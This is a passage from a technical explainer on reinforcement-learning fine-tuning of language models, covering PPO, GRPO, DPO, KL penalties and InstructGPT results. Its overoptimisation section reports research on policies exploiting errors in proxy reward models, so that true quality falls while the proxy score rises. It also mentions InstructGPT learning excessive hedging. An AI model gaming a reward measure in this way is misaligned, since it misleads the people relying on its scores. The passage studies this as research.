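The logits aren't weights, so the gradient still has to travel back through the network. If $s$ is the final residual stream vector at the position that predicted the token, each logit is $z_w = e_w \cdot s$, and the gradient for the unembedding vector $e_w$ is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial e_w} = \hat{A}\,\big(\mathbb{1}[w = a] - p(w)\big)\,s$$

With a positive advantage, the sampled token's unembedding vector moves towards $s$, and every other token's vector moves away from $s$ in proportion to that token's probability. *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives the GRPO gradient as far as the unembedding matrix. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025), a study of RLVR, uses the size of this gradient to estimate how strongly each token affects training. The steps below the unembedding follow from the chain rule, again without normalisation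 and bias terms.

The gradient for the residual stream vector $s$ itself is

$$g = \hat{A}\,\Big(e_a - \sum_w p(w)\,e_w\Big)$$

or, in the example, $-0.7\,e_1 + 0.8\,e_2 - 0.1\,e_3$. This vector points towards the sampled token and away from what the model expected. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so $g$ reaches every layer directly. Earlier layers also receive whatever passes back through the layers above them, and for those layers $g$ below stands for the total.

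An MLP layer adds $\sum_i m_i v_i$ to the stream, with $m_i = \sigma(x \cdot k_i)$. Its two sets of vectors have the gradients

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial v_i} = m_i\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial k_i} = \sigma'(x \cdot k_i)\,(v_i \cdot g)\,x$$

An update changes what each value vector promotes by moving it along $g$ in proportion to its coefficient $m_i$. A vector with a coefficient of 3 moves three times as far as one with a coefficient of 1. The update also moves each key vector, in a way that depends on what its value vector already promotes. If $v_i$ promotes the sampled token over the expected mix, $v_i \cdot g$ is positive and the key moves towards the current stream vector $x$, so the pair will respond more strongly to similar inputs. If $x \cdot k_i$ is strongly negative, both $m_i$ and the slope $\sigma'$ are near zero, and the pair barely changes.

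For an attention head, let $c_j = g \cdot W_O W_V x_j$ measure how much the content at position $j$ would help the sampled token if the head copied it to the current position $i$. The raw attention score of position $j$, before the softmax, has the gradient

$$A_{ij}\Big(c_j - \sum_k A_{ik}\,c_k\Big)$$

The query and key matrices change so that the head attends more to positions whose content helps more than average, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ change so that whatever the head copies points more along $g$. The gradient also passes through the head into the residual stream at earlier positions, including those in the prompt. A reward for "Paris" can therefore change how lower layers process "France", although the program never trains the model to write the user's question.

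The program sums all of this over every answer token in a batch and passes the total to an optimiser. Ouyang and colleagues used Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of that gradient's usual size. A weight with a small but steady gradient can therefore move about as far as one with a large gradient, so the formulas above are a better guide to the direction of the push on each weight than to how far the weight moves.

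### The four networks of PPO

PPO dates from 2017, and OpenAI used it to train a system that mastered the video game Dota 2 before applying PPO to language models. In RLHF, PPO needs four networks: the policy and the value model, which change during training, and the reward model and the reference model, which stay frozen.

Training a weight takes much more memory than storing it. Ouyang and colleagues ran their networks in a 16-bit format and kept 32-bit master copies of the weights. If the gradients took 16 bits and Adam's two running averages 32 bits each, as was usual, a trained weight needed 16 bytes and a frozen one needed 2. For the largest InstructGPT policy this comes to roughly the following, before counting the activations that backpropagation has to store:

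| Network | What it does | Trained? | Parameters | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes the answers | yes | 175 billion | 2,800 GB |
| Value model | predicts the reward still to come | yes | 6 billion | 96 GB |
| Reward model | scores finished answers | no | 6 billion | 12 GB |
| Reference model | supplies probabilities for the KL penalty | no | 175 billion | 350 GB |

A value model as large as the policy would have almost doubled the total. OpenAI avoided this by using 6 billion parameters each for the value model and the reward model.

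### The penalty for drifting

To keep the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors, RLHF charges it for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Each token $y_t$ receives

$$r_t = -\beta\,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and the last token also receives the reward model's score. The term for a single token can be positive or negative. Averaged over the policy's own draws, the log ratio equals the KL divergence between the two distributions, which is never negative. Moving from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.56, 0.34 and 0.11 in the example produces a divergence of 0.055.

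InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$. At that setting, the penalty for a token that has become twice as likely as under the reference model is 0.014 points. If every token in a 100-token answer had doubled in probability, the penalty would be 1.4 points, and the answer's score would have to rise by as much to offset it. A lead of 1.4 points corresponds to a predicted 80 percent chance that the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

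Ouyang and colleagues had people rate models trained with different values of $\beta$. Ratings were poor with no penalty and with $\beta = 2$, and best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02. The policy that would maximise this penalised reward has an exact formula, and DPO is derived from it. GRPO usually puts the penalty directly into the loss instead of the reward, and according to Lambert, many recipes for training on checkable reasoning problems have dropped the penalty.

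### Which token earned the score?

The value model gives PPO a separate baseline for every token. It has the same design as a reward model but outputs a prediction of the reward still to come at every position. OpenAI started InstructGPT's value model from the weights of its reward model. If $V_t$ is the prediction just before token $t$ and $G_t = r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$ is the reward that followed, training minimises $\tfrac{1}{2}(V_t - G_t)^2$.

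The change in the prediction from one token to the next, plus any reward received on the way, measures whether the token was a pleasant or an unpleasant surprise:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

There is nothing left to predict after the last token, so $V_{T+1}$ is zero. Generalized advantage estimation adds up these surprises from the current token onwards and gives later ones less weight:

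$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Suppose the policy answers "The capital of France is Lyon.", ending at the full stop, and the reward model scores the answer −1. The table shows invented predictions for the last three tokens and leaves out the KL penalty.

| Token | $V_t$ before it | $\hat{A}_t$, $\lambda = 0$ | $\hat{A}_t$, $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\hat{A}_t$, $\lambda = 1$ |
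|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 0.5 | 0.10 | −1.39 | −1.50 |
| Lyon | 0.6 | −1.00 | −1.57 | −1.60 |
| . | −0.4 | −0.60 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

With $\lambda = 0$, "Lyon" gets most of the negative advantage and "is" gets none. But this relies completely on the value model's predictions, which may be wrong. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the actual outcome minus the prediction before the token. That avoids errors in the later predictions, but "is" now gets a negative advantage for a mistake that came after it. This averages out only over many samples, as other answers continue from "is" to "Paris" and give "is" a positive advantage. Lambert gives $\lambda = 0.95$ as a common setting for language models.

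### How PPO limits each step

Generating answers is slow, so developers like to take several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step, the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the answers, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

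It then maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t\,\hat{A}_t,\;\text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

where the clip function cuts the ratio off at $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. InstructGPT used $\varepsilon = 0.2$. At the start of a batch the ratio is 1, and the gradient is exactly the plain policy gradient. Once a token with a positive advantage has become more than 20 percent likelier, the expression is constant and that token contributes no further push. The same happens to a token with a negative advantage once it has become more than 20 percent less likely. If a token has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates for other tokens, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the gradient keeps pushing it back.

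In the three-token example, the second token started with a probability of 0.2, so clipping would remove its gradient above 0.24. The step of 0.5 raised the probability to 0.34. Clipping couldn't have prevented that, because the ratio was still 1 when the program computed the step, and it wouldn't lower the probability afterwards. It only stops later steps on the same batch from adding to the change. For a rare token the limit is tight in absolute terms, because a token with a probability of 0.001 loses its gradient above 0.0012. Two variants of the method, GSPO and CISPO, change how the ratio works, partly to suit mixture-of-experts models, which are prone to unstable ratios.

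### What simpler algorithms drop

REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) has no value model. It samples $K$ answers to the same prompt and uses the average score of the other answers as the baseline for each one:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j$$

It also has no probability ratio and no clipping. GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for mathematics in 2024 and later used for R1, keeps the ratio and the clipping. It subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

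$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If four answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the leave-one-out advantages are 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33, and GRPO's are 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation of the scores, the two formulas would differ only by a constant factor.

The division matters more with pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer in eight is correct, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.47, and if four are correct, each gets 0.94. A correct answer therefore produces a much larger update when success is rare. Critics regard this as a bias towards questions where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, and a variant called Dr. GRPO removes the division. Lambert points out that removing it also has a drawback, because a hard question with a single correct answer may be the one most worth learning from. If all answers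 in a group get the same score, neither method learns anything from them.

Both methods give every token in an answer the same advantage. In the Lyon example, "The capital of France is" would get the same negative advantage as "Lyon", and only comparison with other samples could separate the wrong token from the rest. The standard GRPO loss also averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers. In one of Lambert's examples, where every token has the same advantage, each token of a four-token answer receives a gradient of 0.25 and each token of a seven-token answer receives 0.14. The loss therefore penalizes each token less in a long wrong answer than in a short one.

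These methods can work without a value model partly because the starting model is already good. An untrained network with GPT-2's vocabulary would produce any particular ten-token answer about once in $10^{47}$ attempts, so a group of samples would contain nothing worth reinforcing. A model that answers a question correctly a fifth of the time will produce both right and wrong answers in 83 percent of groups of eight. For a model that answers correctly once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1 percent of groups will contain a correct answer.

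Lambert argues that PPO's clipping matters far less when the policy starts from a trained language model and a KL penalty already keeps it close to that model. Researchers developed clipping for agents that learn from scratch, where one bad update can ruin the rest of training. Many teams take only one gradient step per batch, so the ratio stays at 1 and clipping has no effect. Others take more. Tülu 3 made four passes over each batch for its models with 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one for the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable. DAPO, a 2025 recipe for reasoning models, takes 16 steps per batch.

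### What PPO did to GPT-3

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained policies with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all with the same reward model. Each run used 256,000 sampled answers to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt, in batches of 512, each split across eight gradient steps. The largest run took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a day at $10^{15}$ operations per second). Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640, so the reinforcement learning used less than 2 percent as much computing.

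Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The test prompts came from people already using earlier InstructGPT models, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. However, the results were similar with prompts written for GPT-3, and with labellers who had supplied no training data.

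These comparisons measure the combined effect of SFT and PPO, because GPT-3 was a base model. The ratings rose from plain GPT-3 to GPT-3 with a good prompt, then to the SFT model, then to the PPO models.

Other results were mixed. When the answer should have used only information in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. It showed no advantage without that request, and was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for offensive text. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. InstructGPT also hedged on simple questions. The researchers suspected that the labelling instructions, which favoured admitting uncertainty, had taught the reward model to score hedging highly.

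PPO also lowered the model's scores on several standard tests, a loss that the paper calls an alignment tax. The scores below are for the 175-billion-parameter models, tested with worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most plausible ending to a passage.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
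| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the remedy. Alongside each PPO update, the program computed an ordinary next-token gradient on text from GPT-3's pretraining data and added it with a weight $\gamma$. The full objective was

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(x)\big]$$

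with $\gamma = 27.8$ and eight pretraining examples for every sampled answer. This doubled the training time and left the labellers' preferences largely unchanged. OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for the models trained this way.

A stronger KL penalty didn't have the same effect. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team raised $\beta$ a hundredfold, to 2.0, and used GPT-3 as the reference. The reward fell sharply, and the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't fully recover. This is probably because the program computes the penalty only on answers that the policy writes to customers' prompts. Those answers rarely resemble a DROP passage with its questions, so the penalty does little to keep the model's probabilities from changing on that kind of text. Pretraining text covers far more kinds of writing, and the model trains on it directly.

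Even so, adding pretraining text recovered only part of the loss. Without worked examples in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the PPO model 13.1 and the PPO model with pretraining text 15.2. The SFT baseline wasn't the exact model from which PPO started, but its score of 15.8 suggests that most of the loss on DROP came from supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

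## Why does the starting model persist in the trained one?

PPO balances reward against distance from the reference model. The optimal policy for that trade-off includes the reference model's probabilities as a factor in its own.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt $x$, the objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference model. Both parts are averages over the policy's own answers, so they combine into one:

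$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big]$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, find the maximum in a few steps. The reward $r$ equals $\beta \log e^{r/\beta}$, so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\Big]$$

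The denominator gives each answer a weight, but the weights don't sum to one. Dividing them by their sum $Z(x)$ makes them a probability distribution, $\pi^*$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

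Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The fourth and sixth columns show the weights before division by their sums, 1.69 and 6.88.

| Answer | Reference | Reward | Weight, $\beta = 1$ | $\pi^*$, $\beta = 1$ | Weight, $\beta = 0.5$ | $\pi^*$, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 2.14 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 4.03 | 0.59 |

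With $\beta = 1$, answer C has by far the highest reward but gets only 12 percent of the probability, because it started at 1 percent. A policy that always answered C would get a reward of 3 and incur a penalty of $\log 100 = 4.6$, for a total of −1.6. The unchanged reference model scores 0.32, and $\pi^*$ scores 0.52. Halving $\beta$ makes C the most likely answer.

Dividing the formula for one answer by the formula for another removes $Z(x)$:

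$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$$

If the reward model gives two answers the same score, the best policy keeps their relative odds exactly as they were in the reference model. The arbitrary constant in the reward model's scores cancels out of the relative odds of any two answers.

An answer with a reference probability of zero stays at zero whatever its reward. A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so a large enough reward can in principle overcome any low reference probability. An answer needs a reward $20.7\,\beta$ points higher to become as likely as one that the reference model made a billion times likelier. That difference is huge at $\beta = 1$, but only 0.41 points at InstructGPT's setting of 0.02. Training also has to sample an answer before it can reinforce it, which is relevant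 to the separate dispute over whether such training can add abilities.

### Training as a Bayesian update

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with a prior multiplied by a likelihood and then normalised. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the starting model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, then at $\beta = 1$ the best policy is the starting model conditioned on its text being inoffensive.

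This reading suggests a way to sample from $\pi^*$ without any training. In the example with $\beta = 1$, we can draw answers from the reference model and keep every C, each B with probability $e^{-2} = 0.135$, and each A with probability $e^{-3} = 0.050$. About 8 percent of the draws are kept, and among these A, B and C occur in the proportions 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. Korbak and colleagues therefore treat filtering and KL-penalised training as two methods for the same problem. Training adjusts the model's weights to bring its distribution close to $\pi^*$, instead of sampling from $\pi^*$ directly.

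The smaller $\beta$ is, the more the evidence counts, and halving it has the same effect as updating twice on the same evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) explains that a strong penalty produces a modest update, while a very weak one amounts to treating the observation as absolute truth. Korbak and colleagues give their proof for $\beta = 1$, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version for any $\beta$.

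Without a penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward, because the objective includes no term for variety. They list studies in translation, summarisation, dialogue and other tasks where maximising a reward made text less fluent or less diverse. They also cite a method that minimises a different divergence without reinforcement learning and gets comparable results. They conclude from this that RLHF succeeds because of the divergence, not the reward maximisation.

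That argument covers where training would end if it ran to completion, but not how far a real run gets. The RLVR experiments described below stayed close to their starting models without any penalty. Korbak and colleagues also mention that reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, which their account doesn't explain. The formula does produce this relationship in one simple case. If the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, then multiplying the answers' probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ shifts the curve up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$.

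### DPO: the same formula solved for the reward

DPO reads the formula in the other direction. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward for which a policy would be optimal:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible answer, and GPT-2's vocabulary allows $50{,}257^{100}$ answers of 100 tokens. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $\log Z(x)$ cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and use the usual loss for comparisons:

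$$L = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\Big)$$

In the three-answer example with $\beta = 1$, the log ratio is 2.48 for answer C and 0.48 for answer B. The difference of 2 equals the difference between their rewards and gives a predicted probability of 0.88 that people prefer C.

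DPO needs only two networks, the policy and the frozen reference model, while PPO needs four, and it samples no text during training. Its gradient raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a larger weight when the policy's implied rewards rank the rejected answer higher. At the first step the policy equals the reference model, so every pair has a loss of 0.69 and the same weight. Without this weighting, training could make the model's text degenerate. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO in tests on controlling sentiment, summarising and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

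DPO and PPO have the same optimum in theory, but DPO's loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the answers compared in its data. Suppose people preferred answer B to answer A, and training lowers B's probability from 0.29 to 0.20 and A's from 0.70 to 0.10. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.19 even though the preferred answer has become less likely. The lost probability has gone to C, an answer that appeared in no comparison. PPO would then sample C often, and the reward model would score it.

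### Why real training stops short of the optimum

InstructGPT's setting of $\beta = 0.02$ shows how far the optimal policy can be from the one a run actually produces. A one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, so the optimal policy would nearly always give whichever reasonably fluent answer the reward model scored highest. The reference model would still rule out gibberish, because 100 random tokens would need a lead of about 20 points over ordinary prose, but it would have much less effect on the choice among sensible answers.

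The InstructGPT run drew only about eight answers per prompt. An answer with a probability of 1 percent has about an 8 percent chance of appearing among eight, so the program would never have scored most of the rare answers that the formula favours. Korbak and colleagues also point out that there may be no setting of the network's weights that produces $\pi^*$. The same weights have to serve all prompts, and a change that helps with one prompt also alters the answers to others.

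The formula explains why the starting model matters in principle, but a small $\beta$ would permit a much larger change than most developers want. In practice, the starting model probably persists largely because training stops early and the policy learns from its own samples. Stopping early also matters for quality, since the reward model only approximates people's judgement.

### What happens as the policy moves away

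Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect for reward models. Asking people to rate answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on nearly all of the pairs.

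They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these curves fitted the gold scores:

$$R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

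For each method, the coefficient $a$ describes how fast the true score rises at first, and $b$ describes how soon the proxy's errors take over. Under both methods, the true score peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or about 6 nats (units based on natural logarithms) of KL divergence. Its prediction held when they tested it at $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

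Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Random noise in the proxy can't easily explain why the gold score fell. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting more strongly for high proxy scores would improve the gold score less than the proxy predicted, but would never lower it. The proxies must therefore have had a different kind of error. A likely candidate is an error that grows as answers become less like the training data.

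Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that, at a given distance from the starting model, a penalty raised the proxy score but produced no measurable gain in the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was therefore like that of stopping early. They warned that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. It is compatible with the InstructGPT finding that people rated models trained with a small penalty above those trained with none, because a run of fixed length moves the policy further without a penalty. Distances are comparable only within one method, since PPO moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement.

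DPO and similar methods also over-optimise, even though they don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the PPO curve to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the data don't determine the exact form. Correcting the objective for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

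Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Comparisons carry information about only a limited number of answers. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2 \log m}$ standard deviations above the mean, so each additional comparison helps less. Moving the policy much further than $\log M$ exploits the proxy's errors without any more true gain.

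To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the best gold score each proxy could reach. With noise-free labels, the square root of $\log M$ explained 97 to 99 percent of the variance. Plain $\log M$ did nearly as well, and for the smallest proxy the difference was not significant. Under either form, the score rises slowly as comparisons are added. When $M$ rises from 600 to 300,000, the square root of $\log M$ grows by only 40 percent. Aouad and colleagues trained no policy, and instead selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so the test covers proxy quality but not the behaviour of PPO.

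### Staying close without a penalty

Suppose that answers B and C in the three-answer example are correct and A is wrong, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Many policies get a perfect score. One keeps the old odds between B and C, giving them probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033, and its KL divergence from the reference model is $-\log 0.30 = 1.20$. Another always answers C and has a divergence of 4.61. Fine-tuning on a dataset in which every answer is C would lead to the second policy. If a policy instead learned from its own samples, most of the correct ones would be B, so training would mostly reinforce B.

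Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the perfect-scoring policy nearest the starting one. They describe training as two repeated steps, keeping the policy's correct samples and then fitting the policy to them. The first step gives the always-correct distribution closest to the current policy. The researchers acknowledge that one of the conditions is a mathematical property neural networks generally lack.

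The theorem allows for imperfect fitting steps if their errors add up to a finite total. Plain gradient steps on the logits need not meet that condition, and they behave a little differently. The first step raises B's logit by 0.203 and C's by only 0.007 because B is much more common, so B gains on C even though both are correct. The policy loses variety as a result, but it still ends up near the closest solution, since always answering B has a divergence of 1.24 and the minimum is 1.20.

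In their language model experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a Qwen 2.5 chat model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use. Some runs used SFT, with answers from DeepSeek R1 for mathematics. The others used GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty, so the experiments cover RLVR rather than classic RLHF. The team trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO models had lost almost no performance on these benchmarks, while the SFT models had lost a lot, most of all after training on mathematics.

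The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting and the trained model, averaged over the starting model's answers to prompts from the new task. Calculating it requires no data from the old tasks. In the language models, a quadratic curve in this divergence explained 71 percent of the variance in forgetting.

The stronger evidence comes from a small image classifier, which the team could train about 500 times per method. The network first learned to classify clothing and handwritten digits, with any even digit accepted as a correct answer for an even one. Training then continued on the digits alone. The divergence explained 96 percent of the variance in how much the network forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights moved explained 34 to 58 percent, and changes in the activations explained 52 to 55 percent.

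Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier to test the cause directly. They computed the correct labels that required the smallest change from the starting model and used them for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained by reinforcement learning. So SFT forgets more when its labels come from a distribution far from the starting model's, not because of its loss function. In a second test, on the chemistry questions, the team separated the effect of training on the model's own samples from the effect of training on wrong answers. An on-policy method that used only correct answers did about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that also trained on wrong answers forgot about as much as SFT.

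### Two explanations based on KL divergence

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same main finding in *Retaining by Doing*, which first appeared in October 2025. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, again with RLVR. The table shows the gain on the target task and the average drop on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

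| Model | Target task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

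These GRPO runs used a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.05$. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty, the balance between gains and losses hardly changed, except for Llama models trained to follow instructions.

Their explanation also relies on KL divergence, but they measure it to the optimal policy $\pi^*$ instead of the starting model. As derived at the start of this section, reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL, $\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, which is large when the policy produces answers that are rare under $\pi^*$. SFT on answers from $\pi^*$ minimises the forward KL, $\text{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi)$, which is large when the policy rarely produces answers that $\pi^*$ does produce. By the textbook account, reverse KL should cause more forgetting, because it lets a policy drop part of the target distribution, whereas forward KL forces the policy to cover all of it.

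A simulation shows when that expectation fails. The target was a curve with two humps, an old one for existing knowledge and a new one for the task. When the policy had a single hump, it had to leave the target's old hump to reach the new one, and forward KL forgot slightly less than reverse KL (a drop of 0.64 against 0.70). When the policy already had two humps, reverse KL moved the second to the new task and left the first nearly untouched, while forward KL drew probability out of the old hump and caused a drop of 0.12. Chen and colleagues consider the second case more realistic because a pretrained model's distribution contains many kinds of text. Reverse KL also began to forget when the new hump was further away. The simulation has no prompts, though, and a real model can partly separate old and new tasks by their prompts.

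Chen and colleagues also used their two smallest models to test whether divergence from the starting model predicts forgetting, as *RL's Razor* proposes. GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the smallest drop in each comparison, which fits that proposal. Over all runs, however, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Pooling different tasks may partly explain the weak correlation, because divergences were many times larger on the arithmetic puzzles than on the other two tasks. But even within a task, a larger divergence sometimes came with a smaller drop. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama learned general knowledge, SFT on its own correct answers produced a divergence of 39 and a drop of 34.6 points, while SFT on a larger model's answers produced a divergence of 48 and a drop of 28.9 points.

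That first kind of SFT is a problem for the simplest version of Shenfeld and colleagues' account. The starting model's own correct answers are samples from the closest perfect policy, so training on them should have kept the model near its start. GRPO on the same task had a divergence of 4 and a drop of 0.3. Chen and colleagues trained twice on at most five answers per prompt, so the model may have learned those particular answers instead of the distribution behind them. When they generated new answers at the start of each pass, SFT caused little or no forgetting. Both papers therefore support training on samples from the current policy or a recent version of it. Neither shows whether a small divergence from the starting model prevents forgetting or merely accompanies it.

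The protection may be weaker with a learned reward model, which neither paper tested. With pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO's updates vanish once every answer in a group is correct. A reward model's scores have no such ceiling, so the policy can keep gaining reward by moving further. In Gao and colleagues' PPO runs without a penalty, the KL divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. InstructGPT's PPO training was on-policy and included a penalty, but it lowered the model's scores on several standard tests.

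## Which features of the architecture decide whether the training works?

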